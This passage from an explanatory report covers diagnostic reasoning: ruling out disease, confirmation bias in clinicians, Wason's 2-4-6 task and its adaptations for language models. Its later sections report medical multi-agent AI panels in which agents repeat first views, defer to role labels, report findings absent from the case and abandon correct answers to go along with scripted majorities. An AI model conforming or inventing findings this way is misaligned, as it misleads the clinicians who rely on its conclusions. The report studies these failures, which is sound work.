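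Some recommendations relied on very little data. According to the textbook, a doctor could exclude ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, if the patient had never had swollen ankles. The study behind this advice included only 15 patients with ascites. Its best estimate was that about 3% of patients without swollen ankles would have ascites, but the data were also compatible with 15.8%.

Pewsner and colleagues thought a 3% chance of ascites was too high to dismiss, because ascites often accompanies serious illness and an ultrasound scan could settle the question. They accepted a 3% chance of an early sign of kidney damage in men with diabetes, because guidelines already called for regular testing, and later tests could catch a missed case. So "ruled out" means that the remaining probability is too small to act on, and that threshold depends on the disease and on what the doctor can do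 next.

### False negatives, early tests and unusual patients

Few tests can exclude a disease in every patient, according to *Evidence based diagnosis*, and a published sensitivity is an average over the people in a study. Pewsner and colleagues explain that patients who see a family doctor generally have disease at an earlier stage than patients in hospital, which can make a test less sensitive. Sensitivity can also change during a single illness. After a heart attack, damaged muscle releases a protein called troponin, but its level in the blood takes time to rise, so doctors often repeat an early negative test some hours later on a new blood sample.

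Unusual patients cause a related problem. Some people, especially older people and those with diabetes, have heart attacks without chest pain. A study that compares obviously ill patients with healthy people leaves out mild and borderline cases, so the test looks more accurate than it will be in practice. Pewsner and colleagues call this spectrum bias. One of their examples is a pulsing vein at the back of the eye, which supposedly rules out raised pressure inside the skull. The study had compared patients known to have raised pressure with people nobody suspected of having it, but doctors need the sign for the patients in between.

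A contrary finding deserves less weight when the patient differs from the people on whom the test's error rate was measured. The doctor can check for such a difference by asking when the symptoms began, or avoid the problem by ordering a different kind of test.

### Two diseases at once

A finding may also appear to contradict a diagnosis when a second illness caused it. A fever in a man with a broken hip is not evidence against the fracture, since he may also have pneumonia. A diagnosis becomes doubtful when a finding the disease should produce is missing, but a finding the disease doesn't explain counts against the diagnosis only if the patient can have just one disease.

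Doctors often assume that a patient's symptoms have a single cause. They cite Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. The opposing maxim, from the American physician John Hickam, is that "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases". *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient who was vomiting blood, had chest pain and was struggling to breathe, which together suggested a torn oesophagus. The patient turned out to have a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and bleeding in the upper gut.

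Arithmetic shows when each maxim applies. Suppose a rare disease that would explain both of a patient's symptoms affects one person in 10,000, while two unrelated acute illnesses that would explain one symptom each affect one person in 1,000 apiece. The chance of having both acute illnesses is one in a million, so the single disease is 100 times as likely. But if one of the two is instead a chronic condition that a fifth of people the patient's age have, the chance of having both is one in 5,000, twice that of the single disease.

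In *Hickam's Dictum*, Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024) made what they describe as the first formal analysis of multiple diagnoses. MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge* reports that they sorted published examples into four types. The second condition could be a harmless, unexpected finding on a scan, an already known illness, a cause or complication of the main disease, or an unrelated disease with its own symptoms. About 40% of the examples were causally linked, and almost a third involved an already known illness. Of the 265 physicians the researchers surveyed, 79% picked the unrelated disease with its own symptoms as the least likely type.

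They also reviewed 220 case reports from Massachusetts General Hospital and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that the final diagnosis unified the findings in every case. This is weaker support for Occam's razor than it appears, because journals publish cases that make good puzzles, and two ordinary illnesses in one patient don't make a good puzzle. A diagnosis also counted as unifying if it included several conditions, provided that one led to another. In everyday practice, the preference for one explanation may do harm. MDedge cites evidence that older patients with a chronic illness are 30% to 60% less likely to receive treatment for an unrelated second condition than similar patients without the chronic illness.

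### Do doctors who look for contrary evidence do better?

Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 75 psychiatrists a written case designed to mislead them. A 65-year-old man had taken an overdose of sleeping pills and seemed dejected. The psychiatrists had to choose between severe depression and Alzheimer's disease, and 97% wrongly chose depression. They could then ask for up to 12 further pieces of information. A one-line summary of each piece showed which diagnosis it favoured, and six pieces favoured each diagnosis. Mendel and colleagues classed a search as confirming if it included more pieces for the psychiatrist's initial diagnosis than against it, disconfirming if it included more against, and balanced if the numbers were equal.

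| Type of search | Psychiatrists | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 10 (13%) | 30% |
| Balanced | 32 (43%) | 53% |
| Disconfirming | 33 (44%) | 73% |

Only ten psychiatrists searched in a confirming way, although psychologists since Peter Wason have found that habit in many kinds of reasoning. The 30% who were right are therefore only three people. A parallel group of 75 medical students gives some support to the finding that confirming searches do worse, since 19 students searched that way and 37% of them were right. But among the students, a balanced search did about as well as a disconfirming one (73% and 74% were right).

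The experiment's design also favoured disconfirmation. The first diagnosis was almost always wrong, and the full texts behind the summaries contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's disease and only weak evidence for depression, so anyone who looked for contrary evidence was bound to find the strong evidence. Mendel and colleagues did not assign the search styles at random, so the psychiatrists who looked for contrary evidence may have been the ones who already doubted their first answer. They warn that a disconfirming search could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, and they recommend a balanced search.

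Contrary evidence helps only if the doctor gives it enough weight. Elstein and Schwarz list discounting negative findings as a known diagnostic error, and Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues (2022) observed a similar error in *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests*. They gave psychology students and practising clinicians the case of an asylum seeker with headaches and traumatic memories, whose background fitted a common stereotype of someone who fakes symptoms. The participants then learned that he had passed two tests designed to detect faking. Even if half of such patients were faking, passing the first test alone would mean at least an 85% chance that he was not.

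The 42 experts in the first professional group hardly changed their ratings, and students lowered theirs a little after one of the tests. But the main score averages how likely participants thought faking was with how confident they felt, so someone who became more certain that the man was genuine could keep the same score. What participants would have written in their reports is easier to interpret. Averaged over the rounds of information, 61% of the students, 48% of the forensic experts and 25% of the other clinicians would have raised the possibility of faking. Explaining the value of a passed test to another 92 students made little difference.

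### Misleading details and premature closure

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before giving the alternatives enough thought. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it directly by measuring reading time. Fifty-eight medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case came in three versions, one without a distracting detail, one with the detail at the start and one with it at the end. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the detail was prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which could suggest that the cancer had returned. Each student saw every case once, in a randomly assigned version.

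Without the distracting detail, the students scored 27% on average, with half marks for partly correct answers. They scored 17% when the detail came at the end and 11% when it came at the start. The share of answers that named the distracting disease rose from 13% without the detail to 30% when it came at the end and 33% when it came at the start. Students also spent 11% less time per word when the detail came first, which fits the idea that they had stopped looking for alternatives.

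All the students were told to work quickly and trust their first impressions, so haste alone cannot explain the differences between the versions. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that it may have enlarged them. A distraction at the end also lowered accuracy without significantly shortening reading time, so students could make errors without skimming. Al Essa and colleagues attribute the errors to the misleading information itself and regard premature closure as its consequence. They also note that the students may have read on only to confirm their first idea, which would also save time.

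In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) doubts that the students' reasoning was biased, because to them the distracting detail was one more fact about the patient. A past cancer makes a returning cancer more likely, so a program that applied Bayes' theorem would also shift towards the wrong diagnosis. Norman reports that an AI model of such a calculation did so for the cirrhosis case.

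This is a good explanation of why the wrong answer became more popular. It doesn't explain the reading times, and a Bayesian calculation would give the same result wherever the detail appeared. But the gap in accuracy between the early and late versions was small enough to be due to chance, so the faster reading is the main evidence that students settled on a diagnosis early. Speed is not a reliable sign of error in general. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that tried to bias medical residents and mostly failed. The 28 errors that did match the bias took 115 seconds on average, the same as correct diagnoses.

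### Reconsidering a diagnosis with and without new findings

If doctors stop too early, asking them to think again might help. Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, gave ten written cases to nine kidney specialists with more than ten years' experience and to six residents training in the field. The doctors first named a diagnosis after seeing only the main complaint and some background. They then analysed the case in a structured way and gave a final diagnosis. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31% to 66% and the residents' from 40% to 70%. The doctors changed 35% of their diagnoses. Of the changes that turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one or a right one into a wrong one, 96% were corrections.

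But the doctors received the rest of the case data together with the instructions to analyse it, and they would probably have improved a good deal just by reading it. No group received the data without the instructions, so the study can't show how much the analysis added. The specialists also ignored one of the two methods, drawing a diagnostic scheme, in 70% of the cases where they were supposed to use it, and they did about equally well with both methods.

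Deliberate reflection can be tested without adding new facts. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes its steps. The doctor reads the case, gives a diagnosis, and lists the findings for it, the findings against it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then does the same for several alternatives and ranks all the diagnoses. Two reviews found deliberate reflection to be among the most effective ways of improving diagnostic reasoning.

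The group that wrote one of those reviews later tested reflection in a trial, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018). They randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four cases from first impressions or after reflecting on two or six alternatives. Students who relied on first impressions were right 47% of the time, compared with 42% and 41% in the two reflection groups, but these differences could be due to chance. Of the 70 diagnoses that students changed after reflecting, 40 went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

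Reflection put the right diagnosis on the students' lists in 70% to 72% of cases, although anyone who lists several diseases is more likely to include the right one. The students then failed to pick it out. They were rereading the same case, whereas Bass and colleagues' doctors had new results to help them choose.

New evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because reflection on unchanged cases has helped in other trials. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students diagnosed skin conditions from images more accurately after reflection, but their confidence hardly changed and was no better a guide to whether they were right. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of teaching in orthopaedics, cites a study of 79 residents who read cases in which the referring doctor had already suggested a diagnosis. Reflection reduced their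 acceptance of misleading suggestions from 25.9% to 17.6%. It also raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0% when the suggestion was correct, so they had not merely become more suspicious.

Lambe and colleagues suggest that their cases may have been too simple in structure, since earlier studies had found that reflection helped mainly with complex ones, and that students may already reason analytically. Reflection is therefore most promising when the doctor has overlooked contrary evidence in the case. If the doctor has already considered everything in the notes, another look may only lead them to replace a good first guess with a worse one.

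### Warnings about bias and knowledge of disease

Many medical educators teach students to recognise biases such as premature closure in their own thinking. Norman finds little evidence that this reduces diagnostic errors, and notes that reviewers looking for biases in the same cases disagree about which are present. Elstein and Schwarz had already cautioned that nobody knew how common such errors were, and that experts are very likely right in most cases.

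Estimates of confirmation bias vary widely with the definition. In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, software tracked how pathologists worked through cases. It detected confirmation bias in 0.7% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 32.7% for availability, the tendency to favour whatever comes easily to mind.

Al Essa and colleagues emphasize medical knowledge more than habits of thought. They cite their own earlier experiments, in which misleading information had no effect on physicians who knew the diseases well enough, particularly the findings that distinguish each disease from similar ones. A student who has learned to distrust first impressions but doesn't know what distinguishes cirrhosis from a returning cancer still has no way to choose between them.

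Yet clinicians can miss a decisive finding even when they have the skill to detect it. *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations* describes nine trainees who examined patients after receiving the kind of misleading background information that had led to real misdiagnoses. They missed the key findings in 27 of 35 encounters. When the examiners then asked a direct, neutral question about the same patient, the trainees detected the findings in 22 of those 27. The comparison exaggerates the harm done by the misleading information, because the trainees also had a second chance and a strong hint about where to look.

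## Looking for evidence against one's own hypothesis

A veto rule has no effect if nobody looks for the finding that would trigger it. If none of the nine agents asks for an hCG test, ectopic pregnancy remains a possible answer, whatever rule the designer chose for rejecting answers. Psychologists have long used a number puzzle to study how people look for evidence against their own hypotheses, and researchers now give it to language models too.

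### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology students one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers relate, and asked them to discover the rule. The student wrote down three new numbers and the reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether the numbers fitted. Students could test as many triples as they liked, but he told them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. After a wrong announcement, they continued until they found the rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

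The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". The puzzle is hard because 2, 4, 6 suggests a narrower rule. A student who guesses "each number is two more than the last" might test 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and will hear "yes" every time, because all triples that fit the guess are increasing. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 doesn't help, because the guess already predicts it. Only a "yes" to numbers that don't fit the guess, such as 1, 4, 9, can refute it.

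Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Wason compared each student's triples with the reasons the student had written down. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six who were right and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tested more triples before announcing a rule (8.0 on average, against 3.7), so some of the difference may be due to patience rather than a tendency to seek evidence against their own hypotheses.

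Of the 29 students, 21 found the rule, but 15 of those needed someone to tell them that an earlier answer was wrong. Wason pointed out that nobody does this for us in real life. Three students, when told their rule was wrong, restated it in new words. One announced that two is added each time, then that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that the differences are equal. The last two rules are almost the same, and she found the right one only at her fifth attempt, after trying 1, 4, 9. A program that asks an agent for a new hypothesis should therefore check that the new one predicts something the old one didn't.

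### When a test that fits the guess can refute it

Later studies generally agreed with Wason that most people try to confirm a favourite hypothesis, a tendency known as confirmation bias. But *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* notes that the puzzle can be solved without seeking disconfirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987) made the most influential correction in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, arguing that psychologists had confused two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". It can mean testing cases that should not fit if the guess is right, or testing the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong.

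Klayman and Ha call a test positive if the guess predicts that the case will fit the rule, and negative if the guess predicts that it won't. Which kind can refute a wrong guess depends on how the guess overlaps the true rule. Take again the guess "each number is two more than the last":

| True rule | The guess is | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | always get "yes", so they can't refute it | 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" and refutes it |
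| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes it | always get "no", so they can't refute it |
| Three even numbers | partly right | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes it | 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" and refutes it |

Wason deliberately chose a rule that was broader than the obvious guesses. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who tested only triples that didn't fit their guess would have got stuck instead.

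People usually don't know whether their guess is too narrow or too broad, but they may know roughly how common the thing they are trying to predict is. Let $t$ be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and suppose the guess picks out about the same share. Let $z^+$ be the probability that a positive test refutes the guess and $z^-$ the probability that a negative test does. Then

$$\frac{z^+}{z^-} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

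Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have it. The rule wrongly includes 40 healthy people and misses 40 sick ones. Examining someone the rule picked out (a positive test) has a 40% chance of exposing a mistake (40 in 100), while examining someone it passed over has a 4.4% chance (40 in 900). The positive test is nine times as likely to refute the rule because the same number of mistakes is spread over a much smaller group.

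Klayman and Ha think that much real investigation concerns rare things, so testing where one expects a "yes" often serves people well. It fails in the 2-4-6 task because the guessed rule covers far fewer triples than the true one. About one in six random triples fits the true rule, that the numbers increase, and very few fit the guess that they go up by exactly two.

An hCG test for a woman with a suspected ectopic pregnancy is a positive test in this sense, because the diagnosis predicts a positive result. Asking whether her abdomen hurts is also a positive test, but appendicitis predicts the same answer. Klayman and Ha describe people who tried to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert by asking what that person would do to liven up a party, which an introvert could also answer. Platt's strong inference requires questions that separate the rival hypotheses. Their question was flawed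 because it did not do this, not because they expected a "yes".

### Language models in the same game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the puzzle for language models. Each of their 80 test episodes had a hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "in descending order", and began with three numbers that also fitted at least three other rules. For 45 turns the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. It received no verdict on its guesses. Like Wason, the researchers divided the number of tests incompatible with the current guess by the number of compatible ones. (A model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, even if it later dropped that guess, so the score does not show whether it knew when to stop.)

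The paper's eleven models are eight distinct models, three of which ran both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With no special instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly proposed numbers that fitted its own guess. In one example, the starting numbers were 12, −36, −36 and the rule was "all even". The model guessed that the second and third numbers had to be equal, tried 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6, got "yes" both times and kept its guess. Trying 2, 4, 6 would have refuted it.

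Calling this confirmation bias describes what the models do without implying a human-like motive. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) likewise define bias as a measurable pattern in a model's responses, and add that matching a human pattern doesn't mean the model has the human bias.

The ratio is an imperfect measure even of behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but keep the older measure because most of their hidden rules are broad. Some are narrow, such as "all three numbers end in 1". If a model's guess is broader than such a rule, a compatible test can refute it, but the ratio still counts that test as a sign of bias.

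Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But the same model with thinking switched on and off gives a different picture:

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking improved all three models even though they did less testing aimed at disproving their hypotheses, so the gain must have come from something else. They may have made better guesses from the answers they received, which matters as much as the choice of test.

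### Prompts that ask for the opposite

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and test numbers that are opposite in that respect. If those numbers also fit the rule, the feature probably doesn't matter. The other labels triples that fit the hidden rule "DAX" and all others "MED", and asks the model to find both rules. Klayman and Ha report that people did much better on a DAX and MED version of the 2-4-6 task, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. The participants treated MED as a second hypothesis and looked for examples of it, which also served as negative tests of DAX.

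For the six models in thinking mode, the two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the five without thinking, the opposites prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the DAX and MED prompt lowered it to 13%. Across all eleven, the opposites prompt raised average success from 32% to 41%.

More disconfirmatory testing does not fully explain the improvement. With the opposites prompt, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio barely changed (0.36 to 0.37). In another experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three models a list of possible rules, told them that each was equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The opposites prompt doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but one stayed at 79% success and the other rose only from 77% to 79%. The researchers think this version was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much. Alternatively, the prompt may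 work partly by helping models think of new hypotheses, which would not help a model that already has the full list.

### How far the habit carries over

Someone has to write a prompt for each task, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the habit into the models. They recorded the tests that a model proposed under the opposites prompt, then trained a model to propose such tests without the prompt. Qwen3-32B's score on new number rules rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own recorded tests. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own tests, a gain that could be due to chance, and to 59% after training on Qwen3-32B's tests.

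They next gave the trained models a different puzzle, in which the player must work out which objects switch on a machine when placed on it, and how those objects combine. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77%, but the untrained model reached 86% when given an opposites prompt written for that puzzle. Qwen3-8B barely changed (32% to 34%), and the version trained by the larger model reached 38%, a difference that chance could explain.

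The pattern was reversed on competition mathematics. The models had up to five further attempts at any problem they got wrong. Training raised Qwen3-8B's final score from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on a harder set called Beyond AIME. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 73% to 80% on the first set and from 52% to 54% on the second, but neither gain was statistically significant. So the large model carried the habit over to the machine puzzle and the small one to mathematics, but neither clearly did both.

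The mathematics result is also weak evidence about whether the model looks for reasons its own answer might be wrong, because the researchers told it each time that its answer was wrong. The model had to abandon a refuted answer, as Wason's students did after a wrong announcement, but it did not have to find the refutation itself. A model that varied its answers more would also score higher over six attempts.

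### A version with words

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed the game in *FALSIFYBENCH* with Klayman and Ha's correction in mind. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the three starting words come from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate". The player therefore tends to begin with a guess that is too narrow, which only negative tests can refute. The player has up to 20 turns. On each turn, it either proposes three new items and states its current hypothesis, or makes a final guess. A wrong final guess uses up a turn but does not end the game. A second copy of the same model answers the player.

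Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%, and GPT-5-Nano solved the fewest, 12%. The best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with between 66% and 82% for the models without built-in reasoning. Their statistical analysis of all 1,200 games implies that a typical model would have about an 88% chance of success if all its tests were negative and 10% if all were positive.

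That difference probably overstates how much a change of strategy would help. The games whose hidden rule was "artifact", a category that includes everything from guitars to warships, were by far the hardest and also had the most positive tests. The analysis controlled for differences between models but not between categories, so some of the link between positive testing and failure may arise because hard games produce both.

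Bertolazzi and colleagues also classified how each guess related to the true rule, so they could count the tests that refuted a guess. Models with fewer positive tests refuted their guesses much more often. The share of refuting tests ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games than GPT-OSS-20B with a lower share, about 50%, so a player also needs to replace a refuted guess with a good one. In failed games, models more often held guesses that only partly overlapped the true category, and some guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about the words themselves in 92% of the games it lost.

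Both studies find that models which test cases outside their guess tend to succeed more often. Their results on reasoning seem to conflict. Most reasoning models in *FalsifyBench* made fewer positive tests, meaning tests of cases that fit their guess, while thinking mode in *Failing to Falsify* made the Qwen3 models' tests more compatible with their guesses. The second comparison is cleaner because it holds the model fixed. In *FalsifyBench*, the reasoning models also differ from the others in size, maker and training, and two small ones, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every model without reasoning. Newer models have overtaken all the models in both studies, so the success rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

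### When tests cost something and can be wrong

Each of these games has one short correct rule, and a player can use a turn to test anything. In *Failing to Falsify*, the answers to those tests are also always correct. The games can show whether a model picks tests that could refute its guess, and whether it drops the guess when a test refutes it. A question such as whether a company should enter a new market has no hidden rule to find and nobody to answer each test with "yes" or "no".

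Searching for contrary evidence is riskier when the evidence can be wrong. Suppose each answer in the 2-4-6 task has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Ten tests of a correct guess then produce at least one false contradiction 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$), so a player who drops a guess after a single contrary answer will often reject a correct one. A system that searches harder for contrary evidence therefore has a greater need for a rule for weighing it.

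*FalsifyBench* comes closer to this situation, because the model that answered the player sometimes made mistakes. A person who checked a sample of the answers agreed with most models 85% to 95% of the time. Players were no less likely to succeed in games with a known mistake, once the analysis controlled for the share of positive tests. But the person checked only one test and one guess per game, which is too little to show that such mistakes are harmless.

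Klayman and Ha point out that when results are unreliable, some will contradict even the best possible rule. They conclude that the tester should prefer the kind of test whose chance of a contrary result is furthest above that unavoidable rate. Confirming results also become informative, and an unexpected success can shift belief in an unlikely hypothesis more than another failure would.

Some tests also take far more resources than others. In one of Klayman and Ha's examples, a university admits the applicants it expects to succeed and sees how they perform. This can show that its criteria are too loose, but to find out whether they are too strict, it would have to admit some applicants it expects to fail. Looking for the opposite can also take more computation. Under the opposites prompt, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode wrote 58% more text per turn, though QwQ-32B wrote less. Research agents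 that run experiments need materials and machine time as well.

The right test also depends on which mistake would do more harm. Klayman and Ha note that an employer may worry most about hiring someone incompetent, and so should check the people a hiring rule selects. They contrast this with a doctor facing a dangerous contagious disease, who should check the people a diagnostic rule has cleared. An instruction to "consider the opposite" ignores this difference. An agent testing a diagnosis of ectopic pregnancy can instead compare the available tests by their likelihood ratios, costs and risks. It would then order the hCG test early, even though it expects the result to agree with its diagnosis.

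## How panels of AI agents treat dissent

An agent that finds evidence against a diagnosis still has to get the rest of its panel to act on it. Many medical AI systems imitate a hospital case conference. Several copies of a language model take roles such as radiologist or surgeon and exchange opinions over a few rounds, then another copy writes the conclusion. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tracked what happened to evidence and disagreement during this process.

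### What goes wrong when a panel aims at agreement

Zhu and colleagues began with 3,600 logs from six such systems. From 720 of them they drew up a list of ten recurring failures, and two clinicians who read another 360 found nothing that the list had missed. Their method, MedAgentAudit, then had a separate language model look for these failures in 14,400 cases. That is 100 cases for each combination of six systems, six sets of medical questions and four language models. Some of the failures concern dissent directly:

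| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views instead of re-examining the case | 98.42% |
| The conclusion relies on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.76% |
| An agent reports a finding that is not in the case | 16.63% |
| Agents leave incompatible claims unresolved | 9.33% |
| The conclusion ignores contradictions in the reasoning behind it | 5.48% |
| The conclusion keeps a wrong majority answer over a right minority one | 5.11% |

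The first figure sounds worse than it is, because a case counts even if the repetition happens only once, and an agent that was right the first time may have nothing to add. But it does mean that agents seldom re-examine the patient's case when they discuss it for another round.

Zhu and colleagues call the second failure authority bias. In one case about a CT scan of the pelvis, two specialist agents kept their answer in the second round, but the agent writing the conclusion adopted the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology". The label is an instruction to a language model and doesn't give it a radiologist's training. One agent's answer prevailed over that of two others without better evidence, so a panel that sometimes overrules its majority is not necessarily paying more attention to the facts.

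The 5.11% is the share of all cases in which a right answer appeared in the minority and the panel kept the majority's wrong one. For example, one agent noticed on a scan that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged, but two others read them as normal and the panel sided with the two. Because the total includes cases without any disagreement, the percentage doesn't show how often a correct dissenter loses. The rate rose from about 4% when panels drew their first conclusion to between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Cases that reach those rounds are probably the ones the agents couldn't settle earlier, so harder questions may explain part of the rise.

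Agreement on an answer can also hide disagreement about the facts. In one case, three specialists chose the same option while using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent writing the conclusion described this as a difference in terminology. In another case, an agent picked the right answer at first but mistook a label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp. The others built on the mistake, and the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer. A panel that voted on each finding before voting on the diagnosis would have been more likely to catch both errors.

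The discussions did not reliably improve accuracy either. Some panels beat a single copy of the same model, but many scored lower when that model was already strong.

These percentages depend on the auditing model, so Zhu and colleagues checked its verdicts. They asked three medical experts to judge 400 of them, made up of 20 alarms and 20 all-clears for each of the ten failures. A majority of the experts rejected 48 of the 200 alarms (24%) and 6 of the 200 all-clears (3%), though the experts often disagreed with one another.

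Zhu and colleagues conclude that the auditor detects 96.5% of failures. That figure holds only for a sample with equal numbers of flagged and cleared cases, and when a failure is rare, cleared cases vastly outnumber flagged ones. If the average error rates apply to suppressed minorities, about 3.9 percentage points of the 5.11% of cases that the auditor flagged would be real. Of the 95% it cleared, 3% would be missed failures, which adds 2.8 points. The true rate would then be nearly 7%, and the auditor would have found only about 58% of the suppressed minorities.

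### Agents that give in but still represent their premise

When a dissenting agent switches to the majority's answer during a debate, the final vote counts it as part of the majority. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested what remains of the agent's original reasoning. They used questions that take two steps to answer, such as what the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is called. To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The model first answered alone. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again.

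Ni and Zou tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly on its own. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the scripted agents' answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%.

Ni and Zou tested whether the models that gave in still represented Spain by examining their activations just as the second answer began. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's intermediate layers which words it is likely to produce. They measured how often the original premise ranked in the top 100 of more than 128,000 word fragments, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 for Llama.

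A model might have copied Spain's trace from its own earlier answer, which was still in the conversation. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the premise was still detectable in all four models, by 25 to 43 points. Hiding the answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in 89% of the time instead of 8%, so a designer who wants agents to resist giving in should at least test letting each one see its own first answer.

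The title claims more about dissent than the experiment can show. Ni and Zou acknowledge this by defining it as a represented premise, not a belief. The models that gave in also represented the premise behind the majority's answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened the original premise, only the two Qwen models returned to their first answers. Still, a vote taken after the discussion doesn't show which agents found a reason to change their answers and which went along with the majority. Recording every answer before the discussion preserves that information.

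Having the scripted agents state their reasoning had mixed effects. When they named the right country and then the wrong capital, three of the four models gave in much less often (0%, 6% and 8% of the time), while Gemma hardly changed. When they also named the wrong country, the models gave in about as often as before or more often. Stated reasoning exposes an error only if someone checks the step that contains it.

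### Comparing the reasoning where it splits

AgentAuditor replaces the final vote with that kind of check. Yang, Li and colleagues designed it for panels in which most agents share an error but at least one has reasoned correctly (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, 2026).

The treasure-chest problem from Du and colleagues' debate experiment, in which there are twice as many emeralds as rubies, shows how it works. Suppose two of five agents calculate 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595, while the other three double the 175 diamonds by mistake and get 350 emeralds and a total of 665. A majority vote returns 665. AgentAuditor proceeds differently:

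1. It cuts each agent's written reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing. All five agents share the step "140 rubies".
2. It arranges the steps as a tree. The agents split into two branches at the number of emeralds.
3. At the split, a language model called the auditor receives the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the arithmetic, the logic, the conditions of the problem and any unsupported assumptions, and picks a branch.
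4. It follows that branch to the next split, if there is one, and finally returns the answer at the end.

The auditor only has to decide whether "twice as many emeralds as rubies" means 280 or 350, and it can choose the answer two agents gave over the answer three gave. In one of the paper's examples, about sharing pizza, the auditor rejected a branch because it added a person, Kate, who wasn't in the problem.

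A wrong choice at an early split would permanently discard the right answer, as it would in Platt's method of successive elimination. AgentAuditor can therefore keep several branches open for a while, and accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues removed this option. The auditor might also favor the more popular branch, because it can see which agents took each one, so they trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the more popular branch was not reliably the right one.

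AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 points higher than a majority vote, averaged over four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions. Yang and colleagues also separated the questions that the majority got right from those that only a minority got right. GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems described earlier, and AMC is an American mathematics competition.

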